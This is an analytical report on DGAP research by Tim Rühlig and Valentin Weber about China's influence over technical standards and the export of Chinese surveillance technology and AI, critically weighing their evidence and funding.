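# DGAP research on China's technical standards and digital authoritarianism

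## The researchers, their work at DGAP and the basic concepts

The German Council on Foreign Relations, known by its German initials, DGAP, is a foreign-policy think tank in Berlin. In the 2020s, two of its researchers, Tim Rühlig and Valentin Weber, have studied how Chinese technology extends political influence beyond China. Rühlig, who has since left for an EU institute, worked on technical standards, the agreed specifications that let different makers' products work together. Weber works on surveillance technology and, more recently, on China's exports of artificial intelligence (AI).

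DGAP was founded in March 1955. Its founders had in mind British and American institutes such as Chatham House in London and the Council on Foreign Relations in New York. The *Statutes of the German Council on Foreign Relations* define it as an independent, nonpartisan, non-profit association of members. Its money comes from members' dues, institutional support from the German Foreign Office, and contributions from foundations, embassies, associations and companies. In an undated list of sponsors, DGAP names ten donors of 100,000 euros or more, four of which are public bodies: the Foreign Office, the defence ministry, the federal office for migration and the European Commission. The British Embassy in Berlin is one bracket lower, at 25,000 euros or more. DGAP believes that this broad range of sponsors secures its independence. That seems fair for independence from any single sponsor, but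 several sponsors are also the governments and institutions to which DGAP addresses its advice.

Weber works in DGAP's *Center for Geopolitics, Geoeconomics, and Technology*, where Rühlig also used to work. The centre studies geoeconomics, the use of trade, finance and technology for political ends, in the context of rivalry between the United States and China and Russia's war in Ukraine. Its staff look at how Germany and Europe can stay competitive, manage their dependence on others and build some leverage. They write for political decision-makers, and most of their texts end with recommendations.

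Rühlig came to the subject through Chinese foreign policy, on which he wrote his doctorate at Frankfurt University and a book for Oxford University Press. He began working on standards and mobile networks at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in Stockholm, where he worked from 2018 to 2021, and continued at DGAP from September 2021, according to DGAP's *Dr. Tim Rühlig*. From November 2023 to July 2024 he was seconded to the European Commission as a "China fellow" in the president's advisory hub. He left DGAP at the end of August 2024 and is now Senior Analyst for Global China at the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), the EU's research agency for foreign and security policy. A 2023 biography, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tim Rühlig*, lists him as an observer at the European Commission's high-level forum on standardisation and connects him with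 a China task force of the European standards bodies. These ties give him access to people who negotiate standards, but they also put him closer to the European side of the contest than an outside academic would be.

Weber has a doctorate in cybersecurity from Oxford. As a student there, he wrote *Making Sense of Technological Spheres of Influence* for LSE IDEAS, the foreign-policy think tank of the London School of Economics. His later work also draws on the idea in that title, that countries which depend on one power's technology gradually come under its political influence. In 2019 he studied information controls, meaning censorship and surveillance, as a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. At DGAP he first led a project on norms of state behaviour in cyberspace. According to DGAP's *Dr. Valentin Weber*, he now leads China's AI Exports, a project funded by the German Foreign Office.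 DGAP's *China's AI Exports* lists the project's aims as finding out which AI products China sells abroad, how the Chinese state supports the sales and which regions it targets.

### Digital Power China

Much of the DGAP work on standards developed alongside a research consortium, Digital Power China, which Rühlig convened and at first co-chaired with Carlo Fischione, a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. The consortium pairs engineers, who can judge whether a given chip or protocol is hard to replace, with China specialists, who read Party documents to understand what Beijing wants with it. In the first report, Rühlig's *China's Digital Power* (2022), he wrote the chapter on wireless networks with Liesbet van der Perre, an engineer at KU Leuven in Belgium, and Fischione wrote on AI and connected devices with two China specialists.

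That report covered a broad range of topics, from semiconductors to Chinese diplomats' use of Twitter. The second, Rühlig's *Europe's Strategic Technology Autonomy From China* (2023), examined, technology by technology, what European dependence on China would mean for supply chains, security, values and competitiveness. For the third, Rühlig's *Reverse Dependency* (2024), the consortium used twelve case studies to look for technologies in which China depends on Europe. By then the consortium had 21 members at 12 institutions in ten European countries. Both DGAP researchers contributed to the third report. Rühlig wrote with Martin Catarata on European power in standardisation, and Weber wrote with Greg Walton on European suppliers to China's facial recognition apparatus.

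The China in Europe Research Network, an academic network that the EU funds through its COST programme, supported the first two reports. For the third, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology paid for part of the research and production, the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network supported the rest, and the European network funded two workshops. That report carries a notice that neither government endorses its contents.

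### The main texts and their publishers

Outside the consortium, the texts that matter most here are these:

- December 2021: the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China published Rühlig's *The Shape of Things to Come* (2021) with the Swedish Institute of International Affairs and the Swedish National China Centre. Rühlig drew on a survey of the chamber's member companies and on interviews with them.
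- February 2022: DGAP itself published *The Rise of Tech Standards Foreign Policy* (2022), an online commentary, a day after the European Commission presented its standardisation strategy.
- September 2022: the Friedrich Naumann Foundation published Rühlig's *Chinas unsichtbare Macht technischer Standards* (2022), a German-language analysis of what its title calls the invisible power of technical standards.
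- June 2023: Rühlig submitted *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023) as testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. De-risking means reducing specific dangers of dependence on China without cutting economic ties altogether.
- February 2025: the National Endowment for Democracy, a Washington foundation that lives mainly on money from Congress, published Weber's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (2025).
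- October 2025: an outside publisher brought out Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025), an essay on policing by drone and algorithm.
- March 2026: EUISS published Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig's *China – A Fragile Power?* (2026), on China's economic weaknesses and what Europe can do with them. Alicia Garcia-Herrero is an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel.
- July 2026: the Naumann Foundation published Weber's *The Geopolitics of AI App Exports* (2026), a study of chatbot downloads.
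- July 2026: DGAP itself published Weber and Laha's *Marginalizing Europe* (2026), a policy brief on Chinese exports of chips and computers.

"DGAP research" is a loose label, because DGAP published only two of these nine texts and Rühlig wrote the EUISS paper after leaving DGAP. DGAP files both July 2026 texts under the project that the Foreign Office funds. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *China Expands Its Global AI Power* acknowledges that the foundation receives public money and has close links to Germany's liberal party, the FDP. The European Chamber represents companies that want fairer access to the Chinese market. Although none of this makes the findings wrong, it probably affects which questions get funded. A chamber of commerce, for example, will pay to learn what keeps its members out of Chinese committees, and a democracy foundation will pay for a study of repression.

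### What a technical standard is

A technical standard is a voluntary, agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of safety or quality. USB, for example, specifies the shape of the plug, the wiring of the cable and the protocol for exchanging data, so one company's charger fits another's phone. Wi-Fi similarly lets a laptop join a wireless network that runs on another company's equipment. Rühlig points out that standards create larger markets, lower costs and make it easier to buy parts from several firms.

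The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade defines a standard as a document from a recognised body "with which compliance is not mandatory", but companies often have to comply anyway to sell their products. No law obliges a company to build Wi-Fi into a laptop, for example, yet a laptop without it would hardly sell. In Europe, the law can also come close to making a standard mandatory. The European Commission may request a standard to go with a regulation, and if a company follows the resulting standard, its product is presumed to meet the legal requirements. The company may still prove compliance in another way, but this is usually more trouble.

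Engineers write most standards, and companies pay most of the engineers. They negotiate the standards in organisations called standards bodies, usually until they reach a consensus. Rühlig reports that in the global industry consortia for information and communication technology, commercial entities make up 93.6 percent of participants, consumer groups 3.8 percent, universities and research institutions 2.5 percent and government agencies 0.2 percent. One would expect few officials in industry's own groups, so these figures should not be applied to every standards body. There are several hundred standards bodies, according to *The tech standards that shape the future*, a text from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a separate think tank.

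Five standards organisations recur in this literature. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers almost every field of industry through more than 250 technical committees, and each member country is represented by one national standards body. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic equipment. ITU-T is the standardisation arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and its members include governments themselves as well as companies. The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for mobile networks, including 5G. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is one of three bodies that the EU recognises for European standards, and one of the seven regional and national organisations that jointly run 3GPP.

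A formal standard has been adopted by such a recognised body through its own procedure. A de facto standard prevails without formal adoption because a product or project using it has spread. Rühlig's examples are the operating systems of Microsoft and Apple. A developer who ignores Windows gives up a large part of the market, even though no committee ever voted that software should run on it. A de facto standard can also become a formal one. A group of companies developed USB on their own, and the IEC adopted it years later, when most computers already had it.

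The distinction matters politically because the safeguards differ. In a standards body, competitors can read a proposal, object to it and propose an alternative. Whoever sells or builds the most sets a de facto standard, without any such review. Infrastructure can create de facto standards just as software can. Under the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of financing and building infrastructure abroad, a contractor that builds a railway or a telephone network to Chinese specifications establishes those specifications there, whatever ISO or IEC has agreed.

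### Patents and lock-in

Companies also earn money from standards, mainly through patents. A mobile network specification contains thousands of technical solutions, many of them patented. A standard-essential patent is one that anyone applying the standard must use and therefore license. Its owner may not keep competitors out and must license it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Courts in many countries enforce this obligation.

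The patent owner earns a fee on other companies' sales. To take invented numbers, if a firm charges 50 cents per telephone for its patents in a mobile standard, a rival that sells 20 million telephones a year owes it 10 million euros, even if the firm sells no telephones itself. Two companies that both hold essential patents can also set their claims off against each other, so a large portfolio lowers the fees a firm owes, and this benefit may be worth more than the income. A firm whose solution enters the standard also has a head start, because it has already built the technology its competitors must now develop. This is why companies fight over details that look trivial from outside.

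Lock-in is dependence on a supplier because changing to another system would cost too much. It arises gradually, and no one needs to have planned it. For example, a city buys cameras from one company, then the storage and the analysis software that work best with them, and then trains its staff on all three. If the city later wants a cheaper or more trustworthy camera, the new camera may not work with the software, and the archive may be in a format that only the old system can read. The city would then have to pay for a whole new system to change cameras.

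Common standards should weaken lock-in, because a camera built to an open standard can be replaced by any other camera built to it. Rühlig treats standards as inclusive in this sense, but he grants that they can also entrench a monopoly, tie users to an immature technology or, when they deviate from international norms, shut out foreigners. Whether a standard weakens lock-in therefore depends largely on how many suppliers can meet it in practice and who controls the next version. Garcia-Herrero and Rühlig extend the argument to countries with the term "innovation lock-in". In their account, China exports its applied technology through infrastructure projects while gaining influence over global and regional standards, so the receiving countries come to depend on Chinese firms for later generations of the technology too.

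### Digital authoritarianism

Digital authoritarianism is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. Weber prefers a narrower term, data-centric authoritarianism, for political control that rests on collecting, combining and analysing data about a population. Deleting a post doesn't require such analysis, but police who want to stop a protest before it starts need to connect camera images, phone locations and purchases, and to have software that finds the pattern. Weber's 2025 study extends the idea to technologies that are less obviously tools of police work, including brain-computer interfaces, quantum computing and digital currencies.

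Rühlig had already touched on the subject in his testimony on standards, where he used Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras, to show that a dependence can conflict with European values as well as with security. In the other line of research, Weber advises democracies to take a more active part in standard-setting. Equipment design connects the two. If a standard for street cameras includes a function for following one face from camera to camera, that function becomes a normal feature that buyers receive whether or not they asked for it. Exports can spread the same design to cities abroad without a vote in a standards body or a parliament.

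## How China gains influence over technical standards

China's influence over standards abroad grew out of the way it makes them at home. Rühlig calls the present system "state-centric standardisation", in which companies write some of the standards but the party-state still steers the process. Before the government began reforming the system in March 2015, ministries and local governments ran every institution that developed standards. Many of those standards were compulsory, so they did not count as standards under the World Trade Organization's definition. A new Standardization Law took effect on 1 January 2018.

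### Two tiers and five types of standard

In the state tier, the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) still manages national standards, specialised ministries issue sector standards, and local governments issue local ones. The state cut the number of mandatory national standards from roughly 10,000 to a little more than 2,000, and nearly all other standards became voluntary. Rühlig notes that many people in China still treat voluntary standards as binding, and that some local governments use local standards to protect local suppliers.

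The reform added a market tier with two types of standards. Industry associations issue association standards, and individual companies issue enterprise standards, which normally apply only inside the company. Association standards have grown fastest. By early 2026, according to SESEC's *China Standardization* (2026), 8,415 organisations had registered to write them and published more than 122,000, compared with about 50,000 national standards. SESEC, a project through which the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and the European standards bodies follow Chinese standardisation, took these numbers from a former vice president of China's national standardisation institute.

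The associations are formally independent of the party-state, but European and Chinese practitioners told Rühlig in private that it steers them too. A ministry can cite an association's standard in a regulation, which gives that standard more force than competing ones. Party-state institutions can also request a standard or informally encourage an association to write one. For enterprise standards, the government ran a "top runner" contest from 2018 and gave prizes to the specifications it preferred.

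SESEC reports that the authorities cancelled the contest in December 2025, so the state has lost that means of influence, but another has become stronger. Under a new round of reforms that began in 2025, around 5,000 associations may lose the right to issue standards, and regulators now limit how similar a new association standard may be to existing ones. Regulators want to remove poor and duplicate standards, but the reforms also show that the state decides who may write standards in the market tier.

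Private Chinese companies employ less than 28 percent of the registered standards experts in China, and joint ventures and foreign-owned companies together employ about 6 percent. These low shares are not entirely due to exclusion. A Chinese survey of 1,533 listed "Little Giants", smaller firms that lead in a niche, found that over half had never helped set a national standard.

### What European companies report

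For his 2021 report, Rühlig surveyed member companies of the European Chamber and then interviewed respondents in depth. Almost 87 percent of the standards experts who responded called standards important or very important for their company's investment opportunities in China, according to the chamber's magazine, *EURObiz* (2022). Neither the magazine nor the report's executive summary includes the number of respondents, so it is hard to know how reliable the percentage is. People who work on standards are also likely to consider them important.

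Some working groups are formally closed to foreign companies. Elsewhere, these companies face informal limits on their votes, exclusion from coordination, restricted access to leadership posts, poor information and high fees. Companies also complained of hidden political agendas, weak protection of intellectual property and monopolies sustained by preferential treatment. Survey respondents ranked state institutions as the most important actors in their committees, followed by research institutes (often parts of ministries) and state-owned companies.

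### China Standards 2035 and the strategy of 2021

China Standards 2035 was a research project that SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering started and that reformers used to push for further change, though Western commentators have often described it as Beijing's master plan. The actual strategy is the National Standardization Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued in October 2021. Rühlig (2023) points out in *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape* that the Central Committee rarely issues such technical documents.

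The Outline gives international standard-setting the same weight as domestic work. It also calls for more references to standards in regulation and public procurement, and invites international industry consortia to settle in China. It omits some of the project's recommendations, including cutting the number of types of standard from five to two.

The most consequential omission is a proposed Belt and Road regional standards forum, where experts from participating countries would have prepared joint positions for ISO and the IEC and written regional standards. Rühlig learned of the plan from privately obtained documents and from interviews with Chinese officials in 2019, so outsiders cannot easily check the details. He thinks the idea lacked consensus in 2021 and could return.

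*Standardisation with Chinese Characteristics?* (Ferreira Gomes, Okano-Heijmans et al., 2025), a careful report from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, repeats the common reading that China Standards 2035 is a comprehensive strategy that China adopted through the Outline. This blurs an important difference between the two, because the leadership left the forum out of the Outline, and the forum would have rivalled the existing bodies.

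### Four practices in the standards bodies

Rühlig identifies seven practices behind China's influence. Western companies or governments use versions of all of them, but the extent of state involvement differs. Four of the practices mostly concern formal standards.

The first way China gains influence is by building technical expertise. Like China, Europe and the United States pay for basic research, but industry finances most of the work that is mature enough to standardise. China also uses industrial policy, giving tax breaks, soft loans and export credits to companies such as Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker.

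China also gains influence by moving early, since standards are slow to change once set. Western companies try to bring a technology to market first at their own risk, while in China the state takes on much of that risk. The Chinese state sponsored the world's largest 5G trial area, in the Yangtze River Delta, and told the state-controlled mobile operators to build the most advanced version of 5G. European and American operators tended to choose a cheaper upgrade of their 4G networks.

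Western firms cover their own costs of attending standards meetings, with at most some help towards travel. The German standards body DIN gets only about 10 percent of its budget from public authorities. Chinese authorities set numerical targets and pay for results. In 2022, Beijing's Chaoyang district offered up to 30,000 yuan for a contribution to an international standard, and elsewhere support has reached 1 million yuan. Such payments give companies a reason to split one proposal into several, although caps on the subsidies limit this.

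The last of the four ways is to present a common national position. Companies from the same country usually disagree, and Western companies settle their differences among themselves or in private committees. In 2013 China set up a promotion group for 5G that brought ministries, research institutes and companies together before international meetings, and it did the same for 6G in 2019.

The best-known example of bloc voting concerns the polar code, a method of correcting transmission errors that Huawei proposed for the 5G control channel, which carries instructions between network and phone. Rühlig quotes a Chinese academic who says that almost all Chinese companies "coordinated tacitly" to support it at a 3GPP meeting in Reno, and who attributes this to nationalism. This is evidence that the companies acted as a bloc, but not that Beijing ordered them to, and tacit coordination is hard to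 document. Rühlig adds that such coordination works best where countries don't have one vote each, because a large economy can then send many voting companies.

Coordination also makes it easier to take a rejected proposal to another body. Chinese proponents first brought "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocol, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. When the task force rejected it, they took it to the ITU, where it also failed. Parts of the idea later reappeared at ETSI in a limited form. According to Rühlig, the new protocol would have replaced the internet's fairly decentralised structure with a more hierarchical one that made state oversight and censorship easier. Press reports about New IP in 2020 did much to alarm EU officials about standards.

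### Three practices outside them: the railway example

The other three practices spread de facto standards, and Rühlig illustrates them mainly with railways. Large companies set such standards everywhere, but in China the state deliberately creates these companies. In 2013 it dissolved its railway ministry and formed a corporation that coordinates the industry. More than 10,000 researchers at universities, institutes and engineering centres take direct instructions from the party-state on national railway goals.

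The second practice is to sell abroad in packages, because a large home market is not enough. Many governments subsidise exports, but China's state banks also combine the loan, design and construction in one offer. The third practice is to create lock-in, as Microsoft does by being the only supplier of Windows updates.

In a railway project, the steps follow one another like this:

1. A Chinese state bank lends a government the money for a line that it could not otherwise afford.
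2. The loan comes with a Chinese builder.
3. The builder works to Chinese standards for signalling, voltage and traction, and the borrower has to accept them as a condition of the deal.
4. When the line needs spare parts, new trains or an extension, equipment from European or Japanese makers does not fit, so the country buys from China again, possibly for decades.

The Jakarta–Bandung high-speed line in Indonesia fits this pattern, since the China Development Bank lent money for it and a Chinese state company built it. Rühlig also lists lines in Nigeria, between Ethiopia and Djibouti, and between China and Laos. He counts track gauge among the standards that bind a customer, but signalling and electrical systems probably matter more, because China's main lines use the same gauge as most of Europe. Chinese standards also tend to be less flexible than European ones, which makes later adaptation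 harder.

Rühlig's larger worry is that a country that needs Chinese suppliers to keep its trains running may hesitate to oppose Beijing. That is plausible, but his examples show only that the lines use Chinese standards. He does not describe a case in which China threatened to withhold parts or maintenance.

### How much influence China has

Different measures give very different pictures, as Rühlig's own figures show.

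| Measure | China's share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ISO committee secretariats | 5.0 percent | 2011 |
| ISO committee secretariats | 9.4 percent | 2022 |
| ITU-T study group chairs | 1 of 11 | 2022–2024 |
| ITU-T working group chairs | 24.2 percent | 2022–2024 |
| Contributions to ITU-T study groups | 54.4 percent | 2021 |
| ITU-T work items with a Chinese supporter, out of all items | about 23 percent | 2021 |
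| ITU-T work items with a Chinese supporter, out of items naming any supporter | over 65 percent | 2021 |

Contributions are the documents that members submit, so the 54.4 percent measures how much Chinese members wrote, not how much the others accepted. Subsidies for each submission raise the figure. Western participants complained for years that Chinese members submitted many weak proposals, though Rühlig thinks the quality has since improved. The two percentages for work items, which are planned standards, are compatible because only about a third of the items name a supporter.

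Holding a secretariat is probably a better sign of influence, since a secretariat organises a committee's work and helps set its agenda. Secretariats are supposed to be neutral, but in 2019 and 2020 China had recommended half of the standards published by working groups with a Chinese secretariat, compared with about a quarter overall. China held 24.1 percent of ISO's leadership positions in metallic materials but 0.8 percent in health, environmental and medical equipment. Reuters' *European business says technical standards new battleground for China rest of world* (2021) reported a European Chamber estimate, at the low end of the range, that China was responsible for just 1.8 percent of international standards.

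China's patents are also less important than their number suggests. Chinese companies hold around a third of the standard-essential patents for 5G, more than those of any other country. For 4G, China's share was about 6 percent in 2011. But the patent-data firm IPlytics, using indicators of technological relevance, found the Chinese patents to be the least important among those of the main 5G countries.

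China has continued to gain secretariats at ISO. It held 78 in May 2023 and, according to Clingendael, 90 in March 2025, behind Germany with 134 and the United States with 92. It took part in 778 ISO committees, more than any other country. SESEC gives 104 secretariats and fourth place for early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 ranking, where 104 would have put China second. The SESEC figure may include the IEC, where China had 14 secretariats in 2023, since 90 plus 14 is 104.

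Figures on China's role in international standardization differ widely. *China deepens standards cooperation* (Cheng, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the number of Chinese experts active in ISO at about 5,000, while SESEC's Chinese source puts it at more than 14,000. Estimates of the rate at which China adopts international standards vary even more. SESEC's source puts it above 94 percent, while Rühlig cites an estimate from the Rhodium Group and BusinessEurope that it fell from 69 percent in 1998 to 21 percent in 2017. The two estimates probably use different denominators as well as different years.

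In 2023 China held 14 IEC secretariats, compared with Germany's 38. It is seeking more, and the state vets applicants first. SESEC's *SAMR Announces Preliminary Approvals for Chinese Institutions Seeking Key IEC Roles* (2026) reports that in April 2026 China's market regulator provisionally approved 11 applications from Chinese institutions for IEC secretariats or for the domestic committees that mirror IEC work. Three of the applications competed for the same committee, on avionics.

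Recent ITU-T figures that can be compared with the 2021 shares are harder to find, but individual projects continue. In September 2024 the ITU accepted three Chinese proposals on 6G for further study. In June 2026 SAC announced that the ITU would develop a Chinese-proposed security standard for systems that connect vehicles with roads. The proposed standard draws on a Chinese association standard, according to SESEC's *China Standardisation Newsletter* (2026), so a text from the domestic market tier can now become the starting point for an international standard.

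### How standards carry values

A standard also determines what engineers and users consider normal. Soon after Wi-Fi became the international standard, China proposed an alternative called WAPI, which was meant to perform better but protected privacy less well. The proposal failed, partly on procedural grounds and partly because China would not disclose the security algorithm, so reviewers could not examine it.

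ITU-T has written standards for measuring how "smart" a city is. Chinese editors led the work on all those that define key performance indicators, and Chinese participants in this work far outnumbered those from other countries. A mayor who wants a good score will buy whatever raises it, so the choice of indicators can influence how much data-sharing and what level of security seem acceptable. This matters for the surveillance systems that Chinese companies export.

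WTO agreements give international standards legal weight by making them benchmarks for judging whether a country's technical rules obstruct trade. A voluntary standard can therefore affect governments that had no part in writing it.

### Formal bodies or the Belt and Road

Rühlig considers China's rise in the formal standards bodies natural for such an innovative economy, and not a threat in itself as long as China works within them. He calls the spread of de facto standards through the Belt and Road Initiative "by far the most concerning development".

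WAPI and New IP support the first half of this view, since both were openly political and failed once other experts had examined them. The smart-city indicators count against it. Review protects a standard only if enough people take part, and in parts of ITU-T they apparently did not. Rühlig would reply that shutting China out is worse, because it could then build rival bodies. There are signs of this. A Chinese-led alliance for wireless networks started work in Shenzhen in 2022, and he heard of at least five more in preparation. So far the rivals look weak. SESEC counts only about 20 globally influential standards organisations that originated in China, with limited foreign participation. In mid-2026 a Chinese industry alliance gained formal liaison status at the IEC for the first time, which suggests that some of these groups would rather join the old bodies than replace them.

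The second half is harder to test because, as Rühlig says, no registry of de facto standards exists, so nobody can state how many countries use Chinese ones or in which sectors. By September 2019 China had signed 90 standards agreements with 52 countries and regions, but Chinese experts concede that the texts are vague. A more concrete case is Turkmenistan, where registering 83 Chinese standards reportedly saved a Chinese oil company 15 percent of its investment in a gas field. Rühlig knows of no comprehensive study of Chinese standards in smart seaports, and of no case in which Chinese investors brought unsafe or non-compliant standards into European infrastructure. His ranking therefore rests on the reasoning that no committee reviews a de facto standard and that infrastructure built to one, such as a railway, lasts for decades. That is a good reason to think each case is serious, but it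 doesn't show how common such cases are.

Clingendael connects the two channels that Rühlig ranks. In its 2025 assessment, it argues that China signs bilateral agreements sector by sector rather than trying to build a separate regional system. Partner countries that adopt Chinese specifications then become more likely to support them in the formal international bodies, so China changes those bodies from within. If this is right, the Belt and Road matters partly because it brings China votes in the formal bodies, and these bodies deserve more concern than Rühlig gives them. The evidence is thin, however, because Clingendael relies on the same 90 agreements and does not trace any decision at ISO or the ITU back to a railway or telecoms contract.

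The two most recent assessments also differ on what China will do next. Clingendael expects China to keep pushing in the international standards bodies across several sectors. SESEC, writing in April 2026, thinks a weaker economy and geopolitical uncertainty may lower Beijing's ambitions for a while, and expects China to put its more limited resources into fewer, better-targeted standards.

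## How Chinese surveillance technology and AI spread abroad

Most of the technology that Weber studies reaches foreign cities through sales contracts rather than standards committees. In his February 2025 report on data-centric authoritarianism, he traces these exports back to the mid-2000s, when China reportedly sold Zimbabwe radio jammers that blocked whole frequencies at set times. Chinese vendors later sold keyword filters, and then cameras linked to number-plate readers and facial recognition. Weber considers the main change to be that the newest systems combine data from many sources and analyse them automatically.

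### From the camera to the patrol car

His central example is the city brain, a system that merges a city's data streams, analyses them with AI and guides decisions from a command centre. Traffic cameras, energy meters and municipal records send data to a cloud platform, where algorithms find patterns. Some can identify a person by face, gait or voice. As data accumulates, the algorithms can detect departures from normal behaviour, such as an activist crossing a virtual boundary. The system also builds a "digital twin", a working model of the city, and projects it into the command centre. Officers see pedestrians, vehicles, buildings and their own units on one map, and the software suggests where to send patrols. In Hangzhou, the system can also clear the road for police cars.

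Chinese cities have used the same systems to manage traffic, trace infections and monitor river pollution. But faster dispatch also gives protests less time to form. Weber says the algorithms also help police distinguish protests they can ignore from those that threaten the regime. If cities link their systems, it will be harder for people to travel to another city to petition the government.

City brains operate in hundreds of Chinese cities, but there is less evidence of how well they work. Weber's source for the shorter response times in Hangzhou is a 2018 post by Alibaba, which sells the system, and he doesn't name any protest that a city brain stopped. There are also few examples abroad. Kuala Lumpur became the first foreign city to import a city brain in 2018, for traffic. Weber also counts Barcelona, where Lenovo announced in November 2024 that it would add generative AI to search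 video footage. Lenovo doesn't call this product a city brain, and it runs on software from the American company Nvidia, so Barcelona is a weak example of Chinese policing spreading to Europe.

### Brain data, quantum computers and digital money

Weber's report covers three more groups of technology that are further from everyday police work than cameras. Each changes what data a state can obtain.

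Neurotechnology reads or stimulates brain activity, while immersive devices such as virtual-reality headsets record eye movements and pupil size. Both can reveal something about a person's mental state. Employers already monitor fatigue with wearable sensors, Chinese researchers have tried brain monitoring in classrooms, and a court in Xiamen has experimented with virtual trials. Police use is mostly hypothetical. In 2023 a researcher at a Chinese police university examined whether brainwave monitors could serve as better lie detectors, but Weber acknowledges that devices worn outside the skull are still very inaccurate. In his most alarming scenario, which he calls speculative, attackers alter voters' memories through brain implants.

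Quantum computers could eventually break the encryption that protects most online communication. Weber cites an estimate that sufficiently powerful machines could exist in the early 2030s. Dissidents are at risk before then because governments can store encrypted messages now and read them later, and Weber believes some are already storing them. China has tested quantum communication with Russia by satellite. A 2019 plan called for extending such links to India and South Africa, but its status is unclear.

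China's state digital currency, the e-CNY, is already in circulation. Users register with a mobile phone number, so the authorities can trace each payment to a person, and in principle they could block a dissident's purchases. Most Chinese consumers have stayed with the private services WeChat Pay and Alipay. As Weber acknowledges, the authorities can already demand data from those companies fairly easily, so within China the e-CNY would mainly give them the data without a request. Abroad, the e-CNY accounted for nearly half of the transactions on mBridge, a platform for large payments between financial institutions. Individuals have shown little interest, and the app had just over ten thousand downloads on Google's store.

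### How the equipment is sold

Chinese vendors reach governments that have little money by offering free trials and subsidized prices, and Chinese state lenders finance purchases. After a trial, the customer often buys more from the same supplier. Ecuador obtained its surveillance equipment in exchange for oil exports.

Vendors also train the people who will use the equipment. Meiya Pico, a Chinese company that extracts evidence from phones and computers, has trained police in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand. According to a 2019 Wall Street Journal investigation that Weber cites, Huawei engineers in Zambia helped officials get into opposition politicians' phones after the officials had failed on their own.

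Buyers then become locked in to their supplier, because different companies' systems do not work together. China has the same problem at home. In his October 2025 article, Weber notes that Chinese cities and provinces bought from different firms, and that even within one city, police software often doesn't work with other services. Some of the incompatibility abroad may therefore be due to bad engineering rather than a deliberate attempt to keep customers.

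According to Weber, Chinese AI surveillance products have reached over eighty countries, including democracies, and Hikvision and Dahua together held roughly 34 percent of the world surveillance camera market in the first three quarters of 2024. The first figure comes from *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a 2023 working paper by the economist Martin Beraja and co-authors. It is at least three years old and doesn't measure how much each country bought. The second comes from JVSG, a supplier of video surveillance software, which published it under the heading "Popular CCTV Camera Brands". It may reflect popularity among a certain group of users more than sales.

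Beraja and his co-authors also found, in Weber's summary, that China exports AI surveillance disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, and that these governments are more likely to import it during domestic unrest. The economists concluded that governments buy the systems to shore up political control. The timing is stronger evidence for this than the mix of buyers, because a government that only wanted better traffic management would have little reason to buy during protests. It also suggests that demand from the buyers drives much of the trade.

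### What Beijing gains

Weber gives four reasons besides money why the exports benefit Beijing. Surveillance helps friendly autocrats stay in power, and they tend to be more open than democrats to close security ties with China. Beijing can also obtain data from abroad, because a 2017 law requires Chinese companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Foreign police with better tools can find Chinese dissidents who have fled, and some governments, such as Thailand's, are known to hand them over. Every country that adopts similar controls also makes China's system look more normal. Weber mentions Pakistan, Nepal and Cambodia, which have pursued gateways that would route all international internet traffic through a point the government controls.

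The first reason has the most support because Beraja's results fit it. The second rests mainly on Chinese law, which gives the intelligence services a right to the data but doesn't show how often they use it. The gateways resemble Chinese practice, but Weber doesn't show that these governments adopted them because of China.

Weber extends the argument about data to consumer apps, including TikTok and shopping platforms. He writes that Google removed Temu from its store after malware was found in it, but the app may have been Pinduoduo, Temu's Chinese sister app.

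### Can other governments copy the Chinese model?

Weber answers two objections to the idea that China's system can spread. In 2019 the analysts Alina Polyakova and Chris Meserole argued that most governments could not afford to import China's internet filtering and AI surveillance on a large scale. They expected autocrats to prefer a cheaper Russian model based on repressive laws and pressure on internet companies. Weber replies that even very poor governments, such as those of Zimbabwe and Uganda, find money for surveillance because their survival is at stake, and that Chinese financing helps. He adds that Russia itself has relied more on technology since 2019, for instance using facial recognition against antiwar protesters and draft dodgers. His answer is convincing on individual purchases but weaker on scale, because a government that buys some cameras gets only a small part of China's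 system.

The political scientist Minxin Pei made the other objection in 2024, arguing that China's surveillance depends above all on a well-organised network of informers, police and security forces, which a foreign buyer cannot import. Weber answers that China is not unusual in this respect. East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, or one agent for every 6.5 counting informers and part-time spies, and Iran's Basij militia had roughly one million members in a population of 89 million. China had about two million uniformed police a decade ago, fewer than one for every 700 people.

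These numbers do not fully rebut Pei's point, because the Chinese figure excludes the informers he considers essential, but they do show that some autocracies have plenty of security personnel. Countries between democracy and autocracy often have smaller security services. For them, Weber points to training from vendors, though he concedes that it may not make up for the difference. He argues that these governments can scare off protesters without matching China's sophistication.

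Weber also concedes that some governments have built vast surveillance systems but draw no conclusions from them about the population as a whole. They store the data and use them "haphazardly and inefficiently" against particular people. These governments use the equipment they bought from China much as an older secret police would have used its files. That can be terrible for a journalist whom the police want to find, but it is not data-centric authoritarianism as Weber defines it, which depends on combining and analysing data about a whole population.

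### Automating the police

AI might remove this limit by doing work that buyers lack the staff for. In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* (2025), Weber divides Chinese surveillance into three stages. Until the early 2010s, technology showed the authorities where people were and what they did. From the mid-2010s, AI began to support decisions. In the third stage, which he thought was about to begin, generative AI would automate surveillance itself.

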